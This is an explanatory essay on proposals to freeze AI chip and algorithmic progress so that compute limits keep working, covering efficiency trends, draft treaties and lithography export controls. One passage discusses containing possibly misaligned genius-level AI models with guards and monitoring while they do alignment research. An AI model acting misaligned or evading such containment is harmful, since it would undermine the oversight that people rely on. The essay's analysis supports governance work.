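# Halting hardware and algorithmic progress to keep AI compute scarce

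## Why AI capability gets cheaper, and what a freeze would have to stop

Most plans for governments to restrain dangerous AI rely on controlling compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Advanced AI needs a lot of compute, which comes from specialised chips that only a handful of factories can make, so inspectors can count the chips. But a given AI capability takes less compute every year, and each unit of compute costs less, so a limit that covers every dangerous project today will miss some of them later. Some authors therefore propose halting the hardware and algorithmic progress behind these declines. A hardware freeze would keep AI chips from getting better or more plentiful, and a research freeze would restrict work that reduces how much computation AI needs.

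### Training, inference and chips

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs text or other data through the model and adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to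 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Nearly all of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out many calculations at the same time. Computing capacity is usually measured in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide it. Training a leading model takes thousands of such chips. *Implementing a Pause internationally*, by the campaign group PauseAI, puts the hardware behind GPT-4 at 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at $10,000 each, or $250 million. Inference needs far fewer chips. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can then run on a cluster of only a few. Anyone who hopes to control dangerous models by controlling chips would therefore much prefer to act before training.

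### The cost of a fixed capability

The price of reaching some fixed level of capability is a fraction:

cost of a capability = operations required ÷ operations a dollar buys

The top of the fraction depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a given capability requires, and the bottom depends on price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of hardware provides. (A dollar of hardware buys operations per second, so the formula assumes that owners run their chips for the same length of time.) If the required computation falls by a factor of *a* each year and price-performance rises by a factor of *h*, a capability that costs C today will cost C ÷ (a × h)ᵗ after *t* years.

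That formula leaves out total spending, though spending does a great deal to advance the frontier of AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three yearly growth factors, 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms, to get growth of about 11x in what it calls effective compute. Without investment, the product is 4.5x, which is the rate at which a fixed capability gets cheaper. In *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, most of the 5x yearly growth in training compute likewise comes from spending, since the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x. A company that spends ten times as much on its next model will get a better model, but its spending does not directly make last year's model cheaper for anyone else.

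The distinction matters because a freeze would stop prices from falling but would not limit spending. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an "access effect", where efficiency lets more actors reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", where it lets each actor do more with the same budget. In its model, the biggest investor reaches a new capability first, and an actor with a moderate budget gets there later without spending more, because efficiency has improved. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in data on actual language models. Training compute grew nearly 5,000x across the models it covers and drove most of the advance at the frontier, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers contributed 7.5x. Technical progress made its largest difference below the frontier.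 A freeze on prices would therefore slow the followers most. To hold back a rich leader, governments would also have to cap the size of training runs.

### How fast the requirement falls

Estimates of algorithmic progress run from 3x a year to 60x, and the studies behind them measure rather different things.

The 3x figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, and they added terms that let each parameter and each token count for more in later years. They found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved roughly every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months, which works out to a little under 3x a year. The figure is best read as an estimate of past progress, since the data end in 2023. The study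 measured how well models predicted text from Wikipedia and one other standard collection. It covers only pre-training, the bulk phase in which a model learns from raw text, and leaves out everything developers do afterwards, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The paper combines 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, then estimates how much capability rises with compute when nothing else changes. In its equation, capability = k × log(training compute) + b, *b* represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168, which gives exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on *k*,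 which was estimated from twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama. Llama 2 alone would give 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 alone would give 20x. The full range runs from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x.

The highest numbers come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which doesn't use the equation. The author took a series of scores on a composite index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The compute needed falls 16x a year on the median line, and about 60x on an average that uses his own subjective weights. After considering other evidence, he guesses 20x overall, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

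This measures catch-up, or how little compute later developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. They know that it can be done, and they can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique known as distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, while MIRI kept them in. Catch-up is surely the quantity to watch for a regulator who worries about small, hidden projects, but the method is noisy. The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. One critic commenting on the post took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, though he agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up. The figure also may not hold under a freeze, because if governments halted larger training runs too, later developers would have only existing models to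 learn from.

Anson Ho, who led both of the Epoch studies, now has a best guess of 10x a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he explains why nobody can estimate it much more precisely. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, benchmarks go out of date within a year or two, and training models to do well on benchmarks makes progress look faster than it is. He also suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data. If he is right, the term "algorithmic progress" is somewhat misleading, and a research freeze that covered only algorithms would leave a large source of efficiency untouched.

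The gains measured by price are more modest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running models at a fixed level of benchmark performance has fallen 5x to 10x a year. Part of that decline comes from competition between sellers. For openly available models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that hardware accounts for about 1.3x and algorithms for 3x. For training, 3x now looks cautious, and calculations that use it probably understate the problem.

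### How fast hardware gets cheaper

Estimates of hardware performance per dollar agree much better. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this ratio grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. In an older series, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, performance per dollar for GPUs used in machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 1.4x a year.

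Price-performance improves in jumps. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Existing chips get cheaper slowly. In Epoch AI's figures, the H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, or about 7% a year. This suggests that new generations account for nearly all of the gain, which is encouraging for advocates of a hardware freeze. However, a freeze on technology would not stop sellers from cutting their margins, which can be large. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch counts Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made and Nvidia's at a sale price that includes a large margin.

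### Five years of progress, with and without a freeze

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. By its estimate, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Suppose this cluster is just large enough to produce some worrying capability. The table shows what hardware for the same capability would cost five years later if price-performance grows at Epoch's rate of 1.49x a year.

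| What stops | Cost after 5 years, algorithms at 3x | Years until it costs $1,000, at 3x | Cost after 5 years, algorithms at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about $280 | 4.2 | about $9 |
| Hardware progress only | about $2,100 | 5.7 | about $64 |
| Algorithmic progress only | about $68,000 | 15.6 | about $68,000 |
| Both | $500,000 | never | $500,000 |

Five years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year divides the computation required by 243, while five years of hardware progress at 1.49x a year divides the price of computation by about 7.3. At these rates, a hardware freeze alone delays the $1,000 mark by about a year and a half, and a research freeze alone delays it by more than eleven years. Across Epoch's confidence interval for hardware progress, the cost after five years with only algorithms frozen ranges from about $40,000 to $107,000, still far above $1,000.

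The table assumes that both rates stay constant and that neither depends on the other, so freezing chips would not slow algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress needs growing amounts of compute, a hardware freeze would achieve more than the table shows. It is also doubtful that the rates will stay constant. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2x by itself, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The catch-up rates cannot plausibly last long. Five years at 16x a year would cut the requirement a millionfold, so work that needs the treaty's half-million-dollar cluster today would need 48 cents' worth of the same hardware. Ho is skeptical of a similar calculation. His own figure of 10x a year implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years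 apart and whose designs do not look that different.

### Why a fixed threshold has to keep falling

The draft treaty also bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. These thresholds are a proxy for capability, but algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. At 6x a year, this takes about two and a half years. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to cut both thresholds every year by the full rate of algorithmic progress.

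How soon this becomes dangerous depends on how much training compute it takes to produce dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues concede that no one knows, and they set their limits low for that reason. If the first such model needed 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the level that the largest runs have already passed, the compute required would take more than twelve years to fall below the 10²² FLOP threshold if it shrank 3x a year, and nearly eight years at 6x.

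The cap on unmonitored clusters has less room to fall. At 3x a year, the 16 H100-equivalents must shrink to about 5 after one year, 2 after two, and less than a single chip after two and a half. From then on, the rule starts to cover computers that ordinary people own. Barnett writes that if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible. PauseAI (2024) expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware, so it proposes limits on both chips and the publication of algorithms.

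Hardware progress doesn't change the number of operations in the threshold, but it makes ordinary desktop computers more powerful, so they reach the falling threshold sooner. If a research freeze worked, 10²⁴ FLOP would still produce the same capability as it does now, but inspectors would have to track a growing number of ever cheaper chips. With only a hardware freeze, desktops would stop getting faster, but regulators would still have to keep lowering the threshold until it reached what a desktop can do. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips mainly because they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

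## Who has proposed a freeze, and what each proposal would stop

Proposals to deliberately slow progress in computer hardware are older than today's language models. Most authors who now want to stop dangerous AI would limit training runs, and only some would also hold back the chips and algorithms that make those runs cheaper. They disagree about how long the restrictions should last and who should impose them.

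### An early case for regulating chip factories

In 2012 the writer Gwern Branwen published *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on whether anyone could deliberately slow the long-running trend for chips to hold more transistors and for computing to get cheaper. He argues that global regulation of chip factories, known as fabs, could delay brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail to reproduce its mind. The estimates he cites for the computing power required run from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second, which puts the first adequate supercomputer anywhere between 2019 and 2111. He reasons that only further progress in chips could supply that much, and that this progress depends on making cheap processors in ever more advanced fabs. Fabs are few, expensive and vulnerable to governments, though not to small groups such as terrorists.

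Branwen distinguished emulation, which depends on powerful hardware, from AI built from scratch, which might depend more on clever algorithms. He was not trying to stop AI. Slower hardware would make it more likely that AI built from scratch came first, which a government might want if it distrusted emulated minds. Later authors fear that outcome. The distinction is also weaker now, because growth in training compute drove most of the advance in frontier language models, so a freeze on fabs would delay both emulation and AI built from scratch.

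Branwen's reasons for choosing fabs have held up better. By his count, fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, and many well-known chip firms owned no factories. The number of manufacturers shrinks with each process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Twenty companies could make chips at the old 130-nanometre node, but only five could at 22 or 20 nanometres. He compares the industry to a bow tie, with many suppliers and skills on one side, countless products on the other, and the fabs at the knot.

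Branwen thinks the economics would prevent companies from evading regulation by building many small, hidden fabs. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and only huge production volumes can recoup that. Small fabs would make more expensive chips, so evading regulation this way would itself slow progress.

He considers two ways to halt hardware progress. The first is to stop all research, after which manufacturers would find a few last savings in existing methods and then stall. The second is to eliminate the fabs while research continues, which would leave engineers with designs that nobody could make cheaply. He imagines a body like the UN Security Council enforcing the halt, with measures ranging from withdrawing research subsidies to military force, and doesn't specify how long it would last.

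He doesn't claim that anyone should do this. A slowdown would raise the price of processors for poorer countries, and he notes that delays in economic growth kill people. He says he cannot show that the benefits would outweigh these harms, so he assumes they would and asks only whether the plan could work. His answer rests partly on the fact that nobody had seriously tried to slow Moore's law. It had run for some sixty years with generous government support, so its record is weak evidence that it would continue despite determined opposition.

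### Pauses and caps on training

PauseAI combines an immediate pause with a much vaguer long-term policy. Its October 2024 proposal calls for all UN member states to sign a treaty that bans training general AI models more powerful than GPT-4 unless somebody can guarantee their safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has over 10¹² parameters, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if developers expect it to outperform GPT-4. An agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case the pause would be permanent. The pause itself would not restrict chipmakers or researchers.

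The freeze appears in the long-term policy, as a set of measures that governments "should consider". For hardware, the group suggests limits on lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), chip design, and new kinds of computer, such as quantum computers and photonic chips, which calculate with light. A limit on lithography would stop new process nodes, while a limit on chip design would also stop better chips made on old nodes.

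For software, PauseAI would limit the publication of training algorithms and of "runtime" improvements, which get more out of an existing model. It worries about sudden jumps in capability and about methods for training one model across many scattered computers. It would enforce these limits with the same means states use against illegal pornography.

A ban on publication is much weaker than a ban on research. A company that found a cheaper way to train models could still use it in secret. The ban would mainly hurt small projects that rely on what others publish, which are also the hardest for inspectors to detect. PauseAI also doesn't say how long any of these limits would last or how to decide when they should begin, so they are best read as a list of options.

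*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is much more definite but would freeze less. This draft treaty by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, would ban all AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, civilian or military, and require safeguards for those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. Its lower threshold is a tenth of the one in MIRI's draft. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would stay in the regulated range for a little over six years, compared with a little over four under MIRI's draft.

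Each state would enforce the treaty on its own territory and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold, which Miotti expects them to lower. They would also negotiate to create an international agency, which could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and superhuman AI safely.

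Miotti defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in algorithms, methods, architectures or techniques that either reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI or makes AI more capable. The definition is so broad that a better way to filter training data would probably qualify. Yet none of the treaty's obligations restricts such improvements, and Miotti treats them only as a reason to lower the thresholds. He does ban human-level and superhuman AI at any amount of compute, so nobody could lawfully use a very efficient algorithm to build such a system. But the algorithm could already be public, and enforcement would then depend on catching everyone who tried.

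In *Close the Gates* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes indefinite caps on the total computation used to train any single neural network and on how fast the network may run. He thinks 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took to train, may mark the boundary between AI that competes with humans and AI that surpasses them. Running such a model at the speed of human thought takes about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Faster chips let a trained model run faster, which a cap on training alone would not prevent. The speed cap would remove this benefit of better hardware for developers who obeyed it, but chips would still get cheaper for everyone else.

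These caps also need a carefully defined unit. Miotti counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, while Aguirre uses 16-bit operations and warns that chip performance can vary tenfold or more with arithmetic precision. Developers now do most training in 16 bits or fewer, so Miotti's treaty, read literally, would leave nearly all of it uncounted. Negotiators could fix this with conversion factors, as Aguirre recommends.

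### Stopping chips and research as well

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods will cause human extinction. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the book's website, proposes halting AI research and development almost entirely, for decades, because nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins. Governments would stop the production of new AI chips, monitor existing ones, and outlaw certain AI experiments and publications.

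Production of chips for phones and other consumer products could continue. Some factories make both consumer and AI chips, so inspectors would have to check that the remaining production lines made no AI chips. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this feasible because AI chips are distinctive and a few firms control the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the most advanced nodes. They expect another country would need more than a decade to replicate the whole chain. However, a production moratorium limited to AI chips would let phone makers keep paying for new process nodes, so manufacturing technology could advance during the moratorium.

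Yudkowsky and Soares suggest slowing algorithmic research by having governments require an export licence to publish or share certain kinds of work. They estimate that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, but admit that a conservative count could be far higher. Some researchers would break the law, but they would make slower progress without funding or respectable colleagues. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that these are first-draft ideas. They assign the job to "governments" without specifying which institution would run the ban or decide when to end it.

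MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would put an Executive Council in charge, at first made up of only the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would decide unanimously, so either country could block a decision. A technical body beneath it would track chips, monitor training and update the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could act alone to change key thresholds for up to thirty days. A state would have to give a year's notice before leaving, and during that year the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

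The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest it might end once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of success over several years. They think this could take decades.

In addition to its two training thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI lists a ban on post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, above 10²³ FLOP. This ban matters because, as Aguirre points out, a developer who starts from an existing model may need much less computation than one who starts from scratch.

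On chips, the draft is more permissive than the book's website. Owners could keep their chips and fabs could keep making them, provided that inspectors could track each new chip from the fab and verify how it was used. A fab that refused monitoring would have to close. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chip supply chain instead. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. With the chips still in place, it could move much faster. They accept the shorter time to respond because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and because they are optimistic about verification. The draft would restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on ways of making them, so fabs could produce today's chips in growing numbers, but each chip would stay about as powerful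 as it is now.

The same authors give three reasons for restricting research on algorithms. First, steady progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. Second, a single invention could do several years' worth of damage at once, with little warning that the thresholds need lowering. Third, researchers might find an alternative to deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind current AI, that needs so little compute that tracking chips would no longer help. The likelihood of this third possibility is very hard to estimate, since nobody can measure the efficiency of a method that doesn't exist yet. It also has the widest consequences, because the parties might have to extend the ban to whole fields that currently pose no danger.

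### Finishing before monitoring fails

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, recommends a quite different plan, called Plan A, and presents it as a year-by-year story. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed co-author, describes these details in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

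So far this resembles MIRI's agreement, but under Plan A the chip supply keeps growing, and from the early 2030s companies train larger models under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise together. The governments try to get most of the improvement from larger training runs and as little as possible from better algorithms, because auditors can watch the big data centre a larger run needs, while a better algorithm can spread to anyone, including a hidden project. In the mid-2030s the governments pause at models as capable as the most gifted humans and set those models to work on alignment.

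Alexander argues against freezing the technology and taking longer because he thinks the deal would probably collapse if it had to last fifty years. He notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Hidden chips are another reason to hurry. The planners expect to find about 98.5% of existing chips and estimate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

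The remaining problem is that chips and algorithms keep improving. Alexander argues that once university-level hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful governments can work, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. He says some easy measures could slow this progress, but stopping it entirely might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. He would rather the deal achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

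Alexander's objection is a good argument against halting all technical progress, but a freeze might not have to be so broad. Yudkowsky and Soares would exempt consumer chips, and Scher and colleagues hope their research restrictions would do negligible harm outside AI. The objection is strongest if such narrow limits don't work.

Another of his posts, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, gives the planners' estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many to enlist in secret. But if algorithms improved 3x a year, the same model would need only 0.02% to 0.04% of them in five years, even if the devices themselves got no better. Plan A therefore needs to slow algorithmic progress reasonably well.

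Alexander's argument also assumes that the pause in the mid-2030s would be safe. Alexander expects guards, monitoring and secure data centres to contain models at the level of human geniuses, even if the models are misaligned. Scher and colleagues regard relying on such models for alignment research as an irresponsible gamble, since early versions may be neither trustworthy nor capable enough to solve the problem. If Alexander is right, a decade or so may be enough, and governments can let hardware improve. If Scher and colleagues are right, several decades may be needed, and cheap computing would probably make inspections ineffective before then unless governments also froze progress.

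### Pacing AI and freezing its inputs

Plan A would have governments decide how quickly companies may build more capable models, while chips kept getting cheaper. Other popular demands would not freeze hardware or algorithmic research either. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Someone could sign it and still want Nvidia to release a better chip every year. Support for slowing or banning advanced AI is therefore poor evidence of support for a hardware or research freeze.

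Private authors and campaign groups proposed all of the freezes described above. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) instead aims to strengthen the country's position in chips and advanced materials, on the grounds that a country must lead in hardware to lead in AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI suggests that the two countries start with far smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and restrict research only after they have tested ways to verify limits on training.

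The table below covers only restrictions on inputs, so it leaves out the caps on training.

| Proposal | New process nodes | Chip performance | Chip output | Research on algorithms | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slowing Moore's Law* | Yes, by regulating fabs | Yes, as a result | Possibly, by closing fabs | No | No |
| PauseAI | To be considered | To be considered | No | No | To be considered |
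| Miotti | No | No | No | No | No |
| Aguirre | No | No | No | No | No |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | No | Only by ending production | Yes, all new AI chips | Yes, certain experiments | Yes, certain work |
| Scher and colleagues | Restricts research on making AI chips | Restricts research on better AI chips | No, but monitors it | Yes | Yes, for prohibited research |
| AI Futures Project | No | No | No, but controls who gets the chips | Slows it | No |

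## Stopping new process nodes by controlling lithography machines

Branwen's essay and PauseAI's list of options both propose keeping chip manufacturing from reaching new process nodes. The most obvious way is to control lithography machines, because the leading nodes depend on EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Western governments have used that dependence against China since 2019, so there is some evidence about how well such controls work.

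### How light prints a circuit

A fab coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with photoresist, a material that changes where light strikes it. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that a lithography machine projects light through a mask that carries the pattern, shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer, then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy. Other machines etch material away or deposit new material where the pattern has left the surface bare. The fab repeats these steps to build the chip layer by layer.

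Light cannot form a sharp image of details much finer than its own wavelength. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives the limit:

feature size = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25. The table shows the formula's results for the three relevant kinds of machine: immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which has a layer of water between the lens and the wafer; EUV; and the newer "High-NA" EUV.

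| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Feature size at k₁ = 0.3 | At the limit, k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 43 nm | about 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 12 nm | about 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 7 nm | about 6 nm |

Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova (2026) write in *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* that, in practice, EUV machines print lines 13 nm wide and High-NA machines print lines 8 nm wide, both of which correspond to a k₁ of about 0.32.

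The step from 193 nm to 13.5 nm light was very hard. Lenses absorb EUV light, so the machines use mirrors, and even the best mirror coatings reflect only about 70% of it. Es'kin and colleagues cite a calculation in which ten reflections at 65% each leave 1.3% of the light. The source therefore has to be extremely bright, and the mirrors extremely smooth. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, if a mirror were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be one millimetre high.

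None of these sizes matches the name of a process node. Node names no longer give the smallest feature a process can produce, although *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2005 source saying that they do. ASML offers its High-NA machines for nodes from "2 nm" onwards, though they cannot print a 2 nm line, and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes "7 nm" chips with DUV machines. A manufacturer could therefore get around a ban on nodes below some number of nanometres by renaming its process. Negotiators would have to define the frozen node by something inspectors can measure, such as the spacing of the lines or the number of transistors per square millimetre, or else by the type of machine. Counting machines would be easiest, but a fab can make smaller features with a machine than it was designed to produce.

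### Who makes the machines

ASML shipped 44 EUV machines in 2025 and plans to ship about 65 ordinary (low-NA) ones in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines, or about €240 million each. A machine weighs about 180 tonnes.

ASML in turn depends on 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. A regulator would care about the few that nobody can replace. The clearest case is Carl Zeiss SMT, the sole supplier of ASML's optics according to a commentary on the annual report at longform.social. Zeiss's mirrors take months to make and align. Chinese engineers have found that the light source is another bottleneck.

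Besides lithography machines, fabs need machines for etching, deposition and inspection. The main suppliers include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These machines matter to a freeze because a fab can partly make up for lacking better lithography with more etching and deposition. Fabs also use up photoresist with every wafer, so a ban on supplying it would affect even installed machines as soon as stocks ran out.

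These firms also need materials from elsewhere. In October 2025 China began to require export licences for rare earths that ASML uses in its machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*, ASML's finance chief said the company had enough for the next couple of months. The licence requirement gives China some leverage against the present export controls. It would give China little leverage against a universal node freeze, because withholding materials from ASML would help enforce the freeze.

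### A node freeze, step by step

The freeze could begin with a ban on shipping High-NA machines. This would disrupt Intel first, because it has exposed more than a million wafers on them and plans to use them for its 14A node in 2028. Samsung wants to use them for memory chips that same year. But TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, does not plan to use High-NA until 2030 or 2031, so the ban would not stop any node it introduces before then. Governments would also have to seal or remove the High-NA machines that customers already own.

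A ban on High-NA machines would not reliably stop new nodes even after 2031. Fabs can print one set of lines and then a second set in the gaps, a method called multiple patterning. Two exposures on an ordinary EUV machine could in principle give lines of 6.5 nm, finer than a High-NA machine can print in one. The chips would cost more, but fabs could still reach the new node. A freeze would therefore also have to forbid fabs from introducing new manufacturing processes on existing machines, and inspectors would have to check inside the fabs that they complied.

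The next step is to ban the successors to High-NA. Es'kin and colleagues estimate that printing features below 6 nm requires a numerical aperture of at least 0.75, and no such machine is on sale. Features that small would not require a new wavelength. *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024) reports 5 nm lines printed with 13.5 nm light on a laboratory instrument. ASML expects High-NA to support smaller features beyond the next decade, so a ban on successors would have no effect for years if High-NA remained legal. The ban would also not disrupt existing factories, because none depends on these machines yet. Stopping the research would be harder than stopping the product. Es'kin and colleagues, three physicists at a Russian university, designed their two-mirror system with a numerical aperture of almost 1 entirely by calculation and simulation. Building and selling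 such a machine would require a company like ASML and its suppliers.

A third measure would limit upgrades to installed machines. ASML sells packages that let these machines process more wafers per hour, and its *Financial performance* lists more EUV upgrades as one reason service and upgrade revenue rose 26.2% in 2025. New models are faster as well. The current EUV machine handles 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, and the next should reach 260 in early 2027. Higher throughput makes chips at the frozen node cheaper and more plentiful without making their features smaller. Upgrades that improve alignment matter more for a node freeze, because multiple patterning works only if each exposure lines up with the last. A ban on upgrades would take effect immediately, but installed machines would keep their existing capabilities. Some owners would seek upgrades from other suppliers.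 Grey-market dealers have reportedly upgraded older DUV machines in China, according to Tom's Hardware.

Withdrawing service is the only step that would quickly affect what fabs can already do. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that without ASML's maintenance, yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) in Chinese fabs would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months. That estimate is for DUV machines, and nobody has tried withdrawing service from them. Withdrawing service from every fab would gradually shut down manufacturing, including of phone chips, rather than freeze it at today's node. It makes more sense to make service conditional, so that ASML's engineers keep maintaining a fab's machines as long as the fab stays at the permitted node.

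All four steps leave the fabs with the machines they have, and the stock is growing fast. ASML wants to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, which Tom's Hardware puts at about 85 and then 110 ordinary EUV machines a year. If ASML meets those figures, fabs will have about 300 more EUV machines at the end of 2028 than they had at the start of 2025. A node freeze that began then would let all of them run, and the number would keep rising unless the freeze also stopped sales of ordinary EUV machines.

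### The controls on China

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. ASML says it has never shipped one there. Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* reports that in 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked the company whether one might have reached China anyway, and ASML denied it. The Commerce Department has not said whether it has any evidence that one did.

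DUV machines remained legal to sell to China for longer. The United States introduced broad controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and in 2023 the Dutch extended their own controls to the best DUV models, but ASML could still sell many others. Chinese firms bought as many as they could. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A Washington think tank cited in Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* estimates that Chinese fabs had 343 immersion DUV machines by early 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion.

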